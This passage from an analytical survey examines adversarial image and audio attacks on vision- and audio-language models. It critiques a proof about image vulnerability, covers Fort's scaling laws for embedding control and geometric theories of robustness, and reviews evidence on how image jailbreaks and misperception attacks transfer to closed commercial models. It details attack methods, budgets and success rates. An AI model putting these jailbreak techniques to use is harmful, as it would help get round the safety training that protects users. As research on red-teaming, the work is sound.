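### The VMA proof

Wang and colleagues go further than these experiments by offering, alongside the VMA attack, a proof that changes to an image distort a model's output more severely than changes to the text. If the proof held, models would be more vulnerable to image attacks than to text attacks, and better methods of finding text attacks could not remove that difference.

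The proof compares certified radii. A certified radius is a distance within which no change to the input can alter the output. To calculate one, the analyst considers a "smoothed" version of the model, which answers with whatever token comes out most often when random noise is added to the input. Let *p*₁ be the probability of that token and *p*₂ the probability of the runner-up. Wang and colleagues use these formulas:

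*R*(image) = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

*R*(text) = the larger of (1/2ω) × log(*p*₁/*p*₂) and −(1/ω) × log(1 − *p*₁ + *p*₂)

Here σ is the amount of noise in the image, ω sets the scale of the noise in the text, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Wang and colleagues conclude that the image radius is always smaller.

The conclusion doesn't follow even from their formulas. With σ and ω both equal to 1, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the image radius is 1.28 and the text radius is 1.61, so the image radius is smaller, as they predict. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which are also within the range they allow, the image radius is larger, at 0.253 compared with 0.223. The order also depends on the choice of noise. Doubling σ doubles the image radius, making it larger than the text radius in the first example too.

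More fundamentally, the two radii measure different things. One is a distance in pixel values and the other describes the replacement of words with synonyms, and there is no natural way to convert between them. Wang and colleagues assume perturbations of "the same level" but have no way to establish what that means. They also assume a limit on how much the text encoder can amplify a change, then apply it to the image encoder. Such a limit only caps the change in the embeddings, so it can't show that the change will be large.

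Even a correct version would prove less than the paper's summary suggests. It covers only the first token of the output, and a certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest successful attack. A model with a smaller certified radius may therefore withstand larger changes than a model with a larger one.

Wang and colleagues support the proof with an experiment in which adding random noise to an image shifted the model's output probabilities more than replacing words with synonyms did. But synonyms are chosen to preserve meaning, and replacing "open" with "closed" would presumably have shifted the output a good deal. The comparison could also have come out differently with a different amount of noise.

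The attack results are much stronger evidence than the proof. With a budget of only 4, VMA jailbroke the four open models on 88% to nearly 100% of requests from a standard test set. Three of the four had complied with fewer than 2% when the image was unaltered. This confirms that images are a very effective way to attack these models for someone who has the weights, but the paper includes no comparable attack through text.

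### Sound

An attacker can alter a recording using the same loss, gradient and budget as for an image, except that the budget limits how loud the alteration may be. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed this in 2018 on DeepSpeech, Mozilla's speech recognizer. They could alter almost any recording so that it sounded nearly the same to a listener but DeepSpeech transcribed it as a phrase they chose.

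The effect of such an attack depends on how the transcript is used. A user who wants to jailbreak a language model gains little by fooling the speech recognizer that transcribes its input, because they could type the same words. A third party gains more, since background music could carry a command that nobody in the room hears.

Models that process sound directly give the attacker more options, because the sound no longer has to be turned into words first. In *Con Instruction*, Geng, Tran and colleagues (2025) started with random noise and adjusted it until its embeddings were close to those of a written harmful instruction. This worked for both images and sound, although Bailey and colleagues had failed at it with images. The attacker needs the audio encoder, the layer that connects it to the language model and the table of token embeddings, but not the rest of the language model.

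Qwen-Audio, an open model, gave harmful answers to 61% of the instructions when they arrived as optimized sound and 1% when they arrived as plain text. Adding a harmless-looking written prompt to the sound raised the rate to as much as 76%. Geng and colleagues didn't count replies that agreed to help but contained nothing harmful. The same method with images reached 59% on the related model Qwen-VL, so sound seems about as vulnerable as images, at least in this family of models. The 1% is for requests typed without any attempt at an attack, and optimized text would probably have raised it.

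These figures are for sound files that go straight into the model. An attack is harder when the sound is played aloud, because the loudspeaker, room echoes and microphone all change the samples, and a finely tuned alteration may not survive. Carlini and Wagner's recordings stopped working when played through the air. Attackers can compensate by simulating many different echoes and searching for an alteration that works in most of them. *AudioJailbreak* (Chen et al., 2025) used this method and reported that its attacks on models that process audio directly still worked when played over the air. An attack can therefore reach a voice assistant from a nearby speaker as well as from an uploaded file, though it needs a less finely tuned alteration.

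## How much control each kind of input gives an attacker

Better search makes text attacks easier to find, but it doesn't increase the number of possible texts of a given length. A position in the model's input that holds a piece of an image can take vastly more values than one that holds a text token. This wider range matters most to an attacker who needs exact control of the output or wants to hide the attack.

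### Small changes that add up

Consider a model that multiplies each input number *x*ᵢ by a fixed weight *w*ᵢ and adds the results to get a score, *w*·*x*. An attacker who may change each number by at most ε does best by raising every number with a positive weight and lowering every number with a negative one, all by the full ε. The score then shifts by

ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this sum to explain why neural networks misread images that look unchanged to people. The budget limits how much each number can change, but the total shift grows with how many numbers there are.

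Suppose a colour image 224 pixels square is stored as 150,528 numbers from 0 to 1, ε is 16/255, and every weight is 0.001 in size. The chosen change shifts the score by about 9.4. If each number instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically shifts by only 0.024. That is smaller by a factor of about 388, the square root of 150,528. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a cat, the chosen change multiplies the odds by more than 12,000, and the random one changes them by about 2%.

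Because ordinary noise tends to cancel out, a network's tolerance of it is a poor predictor of its tolerance of attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random noise added, and it still misread 86–90% of attacked digits, about the same as a network trained without noise.

The calculation overstates how fast the danger grows with image size, because it keeps the weights fixed. Developers normally start training with smaller weights when there are more inputs, so that the total doesn't grow. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that typical weights shrink with the square root of the number of inputs, so the attacker's shift grows only with the square root. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of inputs but only doubles the shift. The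 paper proves this for most common network designs before training. In its experiments, the pattern persisted after training but faded under a strong penalty for steep gradients.

Real networks aren't linear. Many consist of a huge number of flat pieces joined at angles. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an adversarial image lies many pieces away from the original, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around each image. Yet Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the straight-line estimate closely predicted the damage from attacks. Both findings can be true if neighbouring pieces slope in similar directions.

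Changes to text can also add up, but there are fewer of them and each is larger. If an attacker replaces 20 tokens, a reader can see all 20 changes.

### Measuring control in bits

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much output an attacker can dictate. The attacker could add any vector to the embeddings at the start of a random text, and had to make the model continue with a particular sequence of random tokens, every one of them correct. Fort lengthened the sequence until the attack succeeded only half the time. That length, *t*_max, followed a simple law:

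*t*_max = κ*fa*/*n*

Here *a* is the number of embeddings the attacker controls, *f* is the fraction of the numbers in each that they may change, and *n* is the number of different texts on which the same change must work at once, each with its own target sequence. The attack multiplier, κ, is the number of output tokens an attacker can dictate by fully controlling one embedding. For Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, κ was about 128. An attacker who could change only half the numbers in one embedding could dictate about 64 tokens. One who could change all of them, but needed the same change to work on two texts, could dictate about 64 tokens in each.

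Fort explains κ by counting bits. An embedding of *d* numbers, each stored with *p* bits, offers the attacker *dp* bits. An output token is one choice from a vocabulary of *V*, which takes log₂*V* bits to specify. If the attacker needs χ bits of input to fix each bit of output, then

κ = *dp* / (χ log₂*V*)

Fort calls χ the attack resistance. With 512 numbers of 16 bits and a vocabulary of 50,000, one embedding offers 8,192 bits and one text token about 15.6. (The paper puts the number of possible embeddings at 2^2048, which appears to be a slip for 2^8192.)

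An attack that can produce every possible output sequence must have a χ of at least 1, because each output needs a different input. At χ = 1, an embedding of 8,192 bits would dictate about 525 output tokens, while an input token could dictate at most one.

The measured values were well short of the limit:

| Model | Numbers per embedding (*d*) | Output tokens per embedding (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
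|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

Fort's figure of 16 to 25 bits of input per bit of output comes from the Pythia models. Fort describes the ratio as remarkably constant, which is fair for the Pythia models, since they differ fortyfold in size, but less so for the whole table. Phi-1 and Pythia-1.4B have embeddings of the same length, but one embedding controls three times as much output in Pythia-1.4B as in Phi-1.

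### The test with tokens

If only the number of bits matters, the multiplier for attacks through tokens should be 15.6/8,192, or about 0.002, times the multiplier for attacks through embeddings. Fort tested this on Pythia-70M by replacing tokens at the start of the text one at a time, trying the entire vocabulary in each position and keeping the best token. The attacker needed about 8 input tokens to control each output token, compared with 1/24 of an embedding.

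The measured ratio was 0.005, about 2.6 times the prediction. The token attack used 8.3 bits of input for each bit of output and the embedding attack used 21.7, so text gave the attacker less control in total but more per bit. Fort finds this unsurprising because the model was trained on tokens, not arbitrary vectors.

This is decent agreement for such a crude theory, but the test was easy to pass. Models probably ignore the finest differences between 16-bit numbers, as Fort acknowledges. If only about 6 of the 16 bits had any effect, the prediction would match exactly, and nobody measured how many do. The token search was also weak, because it never returned to a position once it had moved on. A better search would presumably need fewer tokens, which would widen the mismatch. It is safer to conclude only that one embedding controlled roughly 200 times as much output as one token.

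Fort argues that this makes images dangerous, because a vision-language model receives them as embeddings that never pass through the tokenizer. But an image attacker has less direct control than in the experiment, because they choose pixels and the vision encoder may be unable to produce the embedding they want. Fort also put no limit on the size of the change and left limited changes to later work, so the multipliers don't measure what an attacker can do with a small change.

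Image input takes a shorter route into an early-fusion model. Gemma 4 12B turns each patch of 6,912 pixel values, or 55,296 bits, into an embedding, while a text token carries 18 bits. An attacker therefore controls up to about 3,000 times as many bits at an image position as at a text position, although the model may not respond to most of them.

A jailbreak needs little of this capacity. Forcing a specific ten-token opening means fixing 156 bits of output, which takes about 80 tokens of text at Fort's rate. The attacker will usually accept any of many agreeable openings, so fewer tokens should be enough. This fits the comparison by Bailey and colleagues, in which text attacks worked nearly as well as image attacks for jailbreaks but much worse for forcing exact output. The 80-token estimate is rough, because Fort's rate comes from a small model with no safety training to overcome.

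The attack also worked when unrelated text separated the altered embedding from the output. Up to 100 tokens of such text made no visible difference on Pythia-70M, and with 2,000 tokens in between, one embedding still controlled about eight output tokens. A hostile image near the start of a long conversation might therefore affect what the model writes much later.

### How much of an input an attacker can hide in

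An image and a long text can hold similar numbers of bits. An image 224 pixels square, with 8 bits for each of its 150,528 numbers, holds about 1.2 million bits, and a text of 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel, holds about 1.6 million. Images and text differ in how densely the bits are packed and how many of them an attacker can change without anyone noticing.

With a budget of 16 steps out of 255, an attacker can set each pixel value to any of 33 levels, which is about 5 bits, so the whole image can carry about 760,000 bits of changes that a person hardly sees. The budget only roughly predicts what a person will notice. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) show an altered picture of an ox where the changes are easy to see in the smooth sky, and note that an attacker can hide them in the grass.

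How much an attacker can hide in text depends on what counts as hidden. Suppose the attacker has to preserve an existing text, and one word in five has a single synonym that nobody would question. A text of 100,000 tokens has about 75,000 words, so the attacker gets 15,000 choices between two words, or 15,000 bits. One in five is a guess, but even if every word had such a synonym, the total would be 75,000 bits, a tenth of what the small image can hide.

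| Input | Positions in the model's input | Total bits | Bits an attacker can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 224 pixels square | 64 | 1.2 million | 760,000 |
| Speech, 3 seconds | 75 | 770,000 | 290,000 |
| Text, 100,000 tokens | 100,000 | 1.6 million | 15,000 |

The image row assumes 28-pixel patches, as in Claude models, and the speech row assumes Gemma 4's 40-millisecond slices. The speech has 16,000 samples a second at 16 bits each, and an attacker can change every sample by up to a thousandth of the maximum loudness. That limit is a guess, like the assumption about synonyms.

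An attacker who writes the text from scratch has more freedom, because there is no original to preserve. If each token of ordinary prose could plausibly have been any of eight, the attacker can make innocent-looking choices worth 3 bits per token, or 300,000 bits over the 100,000 positions of the novel-length text. The image, by comparison, can hold about 12,000 hidden bits in each of its 64 positions. A third party who can supply only a paragraph of text controls only a few hundred bits.

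An attacker can also hide content in text by cruder means, such as characters that are invisible on screen or white text on a white web page. Neither method has a natural limit on how much it can hide. But an operator can delete invisible characters without losing anything a reader would miss, whereas removing low-order detail from a photograph, for example by rounding its pixels, removes some of the picture along with some of the hidden bits. Often the attacker doesn't need to hide the text at all, because the user never reads the page that the assistant reads.

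The number of hidden bits is a poor predictor of whether an attack will work. It limits how many different outputs an attacker can choose between, but how far they can push the model towards any of them depends on the budget. Cutting the budget from 16 to 2 leaves five possible values for each number and about 350,000 hidden bits in the image, nearly half the original capacity, yet that cut made almost every attack fail in the tests by Bailey and colleagues. The linear argument is a better guide because it predicts an eightfold smaller shift, which can easily fall short of what the attack needs.

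### Whether high dimension makes attacks unavoidable

Several theorems seem to imply that the number of pixels alone makes every image model vulnerable. If so, a developer could only use fewer pixels or refuse images, so the theorems' assumptions matter.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task in 500 dimensions, in which a network had to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. A gradient search still found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

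They proved that rare mistakes must be close to almost everything. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √*n*

where *n* is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 1% of the sphere wrong, the distance is 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.006 in 150,528. But the theorem says nothing about a classifier that makes no mistakes, and Gilmer and colleagues managed to train one. It had a structure well suited to spheres and saw 50 million training points. With a million points, the same design again had mistakes for an attacker to find.

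Shafahi and colleagues proved a result that covers perfect classifiers too. It assumes that the classifier assigns no more than half of all possible images to the class in question. A random image from the class is then either misread already or within distance *r* of an image that the classifier puts in another class, with probability at least

1 − *U* × exp(−π*r*²) / (2π*r*)

The distance is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. *U* measures how tightly the class is bunched: it is 1 if the class is spread evenly over all possible images and larger if the class is concentrated in a few regions. (The exponent is as Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give it, correcting a misprint in the original.)

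For a class of images that look like pure static, *U* can be 1, and the probability at distance 1 is then 99.3%. In an image 224 pixels square, a distance of 1 is a typical change of two-thirds of a brightness level per value. In photographs, however, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so photographs of any one thing occupy a tiny part of the space, and *U* is enormous.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the space of possible images a class fills. For 32-by-32-pixel photographs of vegetable seeds, the smallest box they could fit around a class filled on average about e^(−0.8*n*) of the space, where *n* is 3,072, and the fraction shrank further at higher resolutions. With that value, the theorem guarantees nothing until the typical change reaches half the full range from black to white. They had only 300 photographs per class and made the rest by flipping, cropping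 and filtering them, so real classes may fill somewhat more space, but the estimate would have to be far too low for the theorem to give a useful guarantee.

Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the variety within a class of images matters more than the number of pixels. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, and proved that the best possible defence works equally well at every size if the limit on the attacker's changes grows in step with the image. They then compared enlarged digits, each made up of 3,136 pixel values, with small colour photographs made up of 3,072. The photographs were far easier to attack, even after adversarial training.

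In practice, however, attacks do get easier as resolution rises. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photographs to four sizes and trained 192 networks, each on one size. A ResNet-50 network hardened by adversarial training misread 90% of the seed photographs after a typical change of 4 brightness levels at 64 pixels square, and 1.7 levels at 400 pixels square. The larger images had 39 times as many numbers, so under a pure square-root law the change needed would have fallen about 6.2-fold. It fell only 2.4-fold, so this network did better than expected from the linear argument. The extra change needed to make a network choose one particular wrong label, rather than any wrong label, also shrank as images grew. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the images or the design of the networks.

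Simon-Gabriel and colleagues blame the networks. They argue that a sharper photograph should make its subject easier to recognize, so a classifier that becomes more fragile with resolution has something wrong with it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) describe a possible flaw in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Starting from random static and following the gradient, they collected images that CLIP, a widely used vision encoder, matched strongly to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". These images varied in more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, while real photographs of a given scene varied in about 20. A phrase of random letters gave much the same result as a real one.

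If the images that a network accepts as bedrooms fill almost the whole space, then a photograph of anything else is close to one of them. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) had argued similarly that when the data vary in only a few of the input's many directions, an attacker can move away from the data in any of the others, where the classifier has learned little from training. Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 networks and found that those whose accepted images varied in fewer directions resisted attacks better. This correlation doesn't establish that reducing the number of directions would make a network robust. Even in the most robust networks, the accepted images varied in far more directions than real photographs do, though a few classes came closer.

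A robust classifier may therefore exist even if we can't find it. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), high-dimensional geometry is probably not enough to explain real attacks, and the difficulty may be in finding a robust classifier with the algorithms available.

### Fragile features

Another explanation hardly depends on dimension. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that images contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that do predict what a picture shows. A network trained only for accuracy uses these patterns alongside visible features such as ears and tails. An attacker who adds the faint patterns of a cat to a picture of a dog therefore gives the network real evidence of a cat.

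They tested this by training a new network on attacks against an existing one. They altered each picture in a standard training set slightly so that the existing network would put it in another class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looked wrongly labelled throughout. The new network still sorted unaltered pictures from ten classes with 63.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

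The new labels in that version were random, so visible features might have helped the network somewhat. In a second version, all images in a class received the same wrong label. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will call real dogs cats. Accuracy still reached 43.7%, which is stronger evidence than the higher figure because relying on visible features would have lowered accuracy.

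The theory also explains why an attack computed on one network often works on another. Both have learned the same faint patterns from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues allow that some attacks may have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one network's weights and use no predictive pattern. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are, arguing that really useful features should also let a model learn good general-purpose representations.

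A defender can remove a blind spot without making the model less accurate. But training the model to ignore faint, predictive patterns can make it less accurate on ordinary pictures, so part of the usefulness of image input may depend on the same detail that attackers exploit.

### Human vision as a counterexample

People also see in high resolution, and nobody has yet made a person mistake an elephant for a clock by faintly altering a photograph. If human vision resists such attacks, having many inputs can't make them unavoidable. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that this resistance would prove robust recognition possible, much as the brain's ability to recognize objects once suggested that machines could do so too.

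To test this, they computed alterations that fooled ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each that imitates the blurring of the eye. The budget was 32, large enough for people to see the alteration. The 38 participants saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second and chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. The alterations influenced their choices. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design, also with 38 people, in which errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with pictures that had the same alteration upside down.

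Some of that rise may have come from the alteration covering up useful parts of the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran three more experiments, each with nearly 400 people, no time limit and budgets from 2 to 16. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, often when the photograph showed something else. They picked the version that networks scored as more cat-like about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and the effect grew with the budget.

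So people do respond to some of the patterns that fool networks, which fits the theory of Ilyas and colleagues. But the response is tiny, and it appeared when the visible content of the pictures did not help them choose, whereas in a network the faint pattern overrides the visible content. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* gives stronger grounds for doubt. It examined a wider range of images made to fool networks and found that people's agreement with the networks fell almost to chance once the experiments controlled for superficial cues such as colour and for the choice of possible answers.

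The comparison with machines isn't quite fair, because nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain. All of these experiments tested people with transfer attacks, which are weaker than the white-box attacks that reliably defeat networks. Veerabadran and colleagues describe one attempt to come closer to a white-box attack, in which Yuan and colleagues (2020) trained a network to imitate face-recognition cells in monkeys and used it to alter pictures. Both monkeys and people responded as the network predicted, but the alterations were easy to see. Human vision is therefore good evidence that a system can resist attacks computed on other systems, but weaker evidence that it could resist an attack computed on itself.

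## Whether adversarial images work on models whose weights are hidden

Researchers' near-perfect success rates on open models are weak evidence about the leading commercial assistants, whose weights are secret. Much of the practical risk depends on whether an image computed on one model also works on another.

Some attackers do have the weights. *MIRAGE* (2026), which presents an attack on web-browsing agents, points out that people increasingly run open models on their own machines.

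An attacker who can't see a model's weights could try to estimate the gradient by sending queries, changing one pixel value at a time and measuring how the reply shifts. For an image 224 pixels square, a single step would take about 150,000 queries, and the service may not reveal the probabilities needed to detect such small shifts. More efficient methods need fewer queries, but the operator may still notice many nearly identical images, whereas a transfer attack needs no such queries.

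### Jailbreak images computed on open models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open models. They paired harmful requests with replies that would help a criminal, and adjusted an image until the attacked model gave those replies a high probability. Then they tried the image on other models and used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and useful the models' replies were.

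The image always jailbroke the model it was computed on, within about 500 steps, and safety training didn't slow the attack. The image had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. An image computed on eight models at once jailbroke all eight, in about as many steps as a single model takes, but failed on every model outside the group.

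Adversarial images transferred only between nearly identical models. Four models began with the same vision encoder, language model and adapter, and differed only in their later training data. An image computed on one model raised the average score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the attacked model.

Further training weakened the effect. After one pass through its training data, a model scored about 87.5% on the image computed for it. After three passes, it scored about 40% on that image, not far above the 30% it scored without an attack. With one exception, images computed on eight close relatives of a model scored near the maximum on that model. A model whose adapter was trained alone before the language model was trained with it resisted every such image.

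Outsiders don't have eight models closely related to GPT or Claude. But a company that lightly retrains an open model for its own product probably can't rely on hiding the new weights, because an attacker can download the original and make closely related models from it.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the images may fail to transfer because there are so many possible images to choose from. A string of 20 tokens has roughly 10^100 possible versions, while an image 512 pixels square has about 10^1,900,000. The search can therefore settle on an image that exploits quirks of the attacked models, and even attacking eight models at once rules out too few of these images. If this is right, the large number of possible images makes white-box attacks more effective but also makes them less likely to work on other models.

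They don't claim that transferable jailbreaks are impossible, and they lacked the computing power to try more elaborate attacks. That caution is sensible, because optimized text also looked weak against chat models until researchers developed greedy coordinate search.

### An explanation from geometry

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that transfer depends on where in the network an attack acts. Consider a network that turns an input *x* into a list of internal numbers, φ(*x*), then multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

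*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*)

Another network can compute the same function with different internal numbers. Suppose it uses *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) in place of φ(*x*), where *Q* is an invertible matrix, and *Q*ᵀ*w* in place of *w*. The matrices cancel:

(*Q*ᵀ*w*) · (*Q*⁻¹φ(*x*)) = *w* · φ(*x*)

The two networks agree on every input, including every input that an attacker has altered. An attack on the input therefore transfers perfectly.

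An attack on the internal numbers usually doesn't transfer to another network. If the attacker adds δ to them, the original network's output shifts by *w* · δ and the other's by *w* · (*Q*δ). These shifts are equal for every δ only if *w*ᵀ*Q* = *w*ᵀ, so the geometry of the two networks has to match in the direction that affects the output.

For example, suppose a network's internal numbers are (2, 5) and its weights are (1, 0), so its output is 2. A second network stores the same numbers in reverse order, (5, 2), with weights (0, 1), so its output is also 2. Adding (3, 0) to the first network's internal numbers raises its output to 5. Adding (3, 0) to the second network's internal numbers gives (8, 2), and its output stays at 2.

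Gupta and colleagues also work out what happens when *Q* is a random rotation. If the attack is the best possible one for the original network, the average size of its effect on the other, as a fraction of the original effect, is about

√(2 / π*H*)

where *H* is the number of internal numbers. For a list of 3,840, the length of an embedding in Gemma 4 12B, that is 1.3%. Half the time, the remaining effect pushes the output the wrong way.

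The argument needs another step to cover images, because an image is also an input. If two vision-language models gave the same answer to every possible image, an attack on the pixels would transfer perfectly. Gupta and colleagues respond that text is the natural input of these models, and that an image acts more like a change to their internal representations. Each model's adapter places images among the embeddings differently, so two models can give the same answers about ordinary photographs but different answers about an image unlike anything in their training. This argument is only an analogy, so the case rests mainly on the experiments.

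The first experiment used ten small image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Pixel attacks made for one classifier worked about as well on the others, or slightly worse. Attacks on a classifier's internal numbers rarely transferred, although those on the earliest layer occasionally did.

For language models, the researchers optimized 80 embeddings that didn't have to match any token. These jailbroke the attacked model unreliably and mostly had no effect on independently developed models. They transferred among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that differed in the amount and kind of extra training. The internal vectors of those versions pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means the same direction), compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

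The most relevant test used text to attack vision-language models from the family in which image jailbreaks had failed to transfer. Gupta and colleagues used greedy coordinate search to optimize text strings against two models at a time, then tried each string on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and were often higher when the models shared a language model. This suggests that jailbreaks could transfer between these models, but only as text.

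A further experiment suggests that the adapter is the obstacle to transfer. The researchers skipped the vision encoder and the adapter and optimized image embeddings for the language model alone, and the resulting attacks transferred. Attackers cannot upload embeddings to a commercial assistant, but the result suggests that the language models themselves respond to such attacks in similar ways.

The study covered only adapter models. According to Gupta and colleagues, other researchers found no transfer between Chameleon models, which use early fusion, and they suspect the same cause. They also warn that image jailbreaks could start to transfer if, as some researchers argue, models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow.

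### More recent jailbreaks

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces UltraBreak, a method that tries to limit the attacker's freedom in searching for an image. It favours smooth patterns that still work after the image is moved, rotated or resized. It also rewards replies that have the meaning the attacker wants, whereas earlier attacks required exact words. With these changes, the search tends to produce recognizable shapes and letters.

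They report strong transfer from a single open model, which fits Schaeffer and colleagues' suspicion that unrestricted searches exploit quirks. Their commercial targets were GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small and well behind current models.

*Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 52.3% and 68.9% on two targets, the second of which was Gemini. These rates were only 4.8 and 3.6 points higher than the comparison attack's, so either image jailbreaks now transfer fairly generally or the test was lenient. A GPT model judged the replies, and the paper treats those judgments as an automatic measure rather than a gold standard.

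It is therefore no longer safe to assume that image jailbreaks don't transfer. But there is little evidence that they work on the best commercial models, and a user who wants to jailbreak one can also try text strings computed on open models. Strings by Zou and colleagues transferred to GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard in 2023, although later work has questioned how general such strings are.

### Making a commercial model describe another picture

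Attacks that change what a model recognizes in a picture transfer much better. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) paired each of 1,000 photographs with an unrelated target picture. They altered each photograph until five open vision models represented it much as they represented the target, changing each pixel's color values by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Then they asked commercial models to describe the altered photograph in no more than 25 words.

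They also had each commercial model describe the real target picture. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of at least 0.5 counted as a success.

In August 2026 they tested five recent models:

| Model | Best earlier attack (% success) | New attack (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3 | 61.4 |
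| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3 | 81.2 |

The new attack had an average success rate of 66.7%, compared with 75.0% on six slightly older commercial models and 86.3% on six open ones. The GPT-5.6 models were harder to fool than GPT-5.5 (69.6%), as was Claude Opus 5 compared with Opus 4.8 (82.2%), but Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier to fool than Gemini 3.5 Flash (77.6%). The tests did not include GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, but the small, mixed changes between the tested generations give little reason to expect that these models are immune.

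The attacks have improved much faster than the models. On the six older commercial models, two attacks published in 2025 succeeded less than 1% of the time, while a third from the same year reached 35%. Anyone who had tested only the weakest attack would have concluded that misperception doesn't transfer. This is another reason to treat the failures of image jailbreaks in 2024 as provisional.

More than one laboratory has found the basic result. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) present a rival method, FRA-Attack, in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, and use a very similar test. Both groups also measured an older attack, M-Attack-v2, on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Jia and colleagues got 38.3% and 63.0%, and Yuan and colleagues got 37.9% and 62.9%, although their set-ups differed somewhat.

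The number of vision encoders used to compute the images helps to explain why FRA-Attack works. When Yuan and colleagues used one encoder, the success rate was 6% on GPT-5.4, 14% on Gemini and 23% on Claude. With three encoders, it rose to between 45% and 77%. By contrast, adding models made no difference to Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreaks, except among closely related models.

Letting the target model reason at length barely changed the results. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 44.5% of the time without extended reasoning and 46.1% with it. The model presumably reasons from a misreading of the image and has no other evidence to correct it.

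The attack needs a fairly large perturbation budget, which is the limit on how much it can change the image. Averaged over three commercial models, it succeeded 4% of the time with a budget of 4, 28% with 8, 60% with 16 and 80% with 32. A third party who needs the picture to look untouched, especially in smooth areas such as sky, may therefore have to accept a lower success rate.

The attacks can also work outside developer interfaces. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdescribing altered images in their ordinary browser versions. All three described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza as elephants. These are selected examples, so they show only that any processing the websites apply doesn't always stop the attack. Jia and colleagues similarly found that compression and other input defences made attacks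 succeed less often but didn't stop them all. All these results come from researchers' own tests and can't show how often real attackers use such images.

### How much the threshold matters

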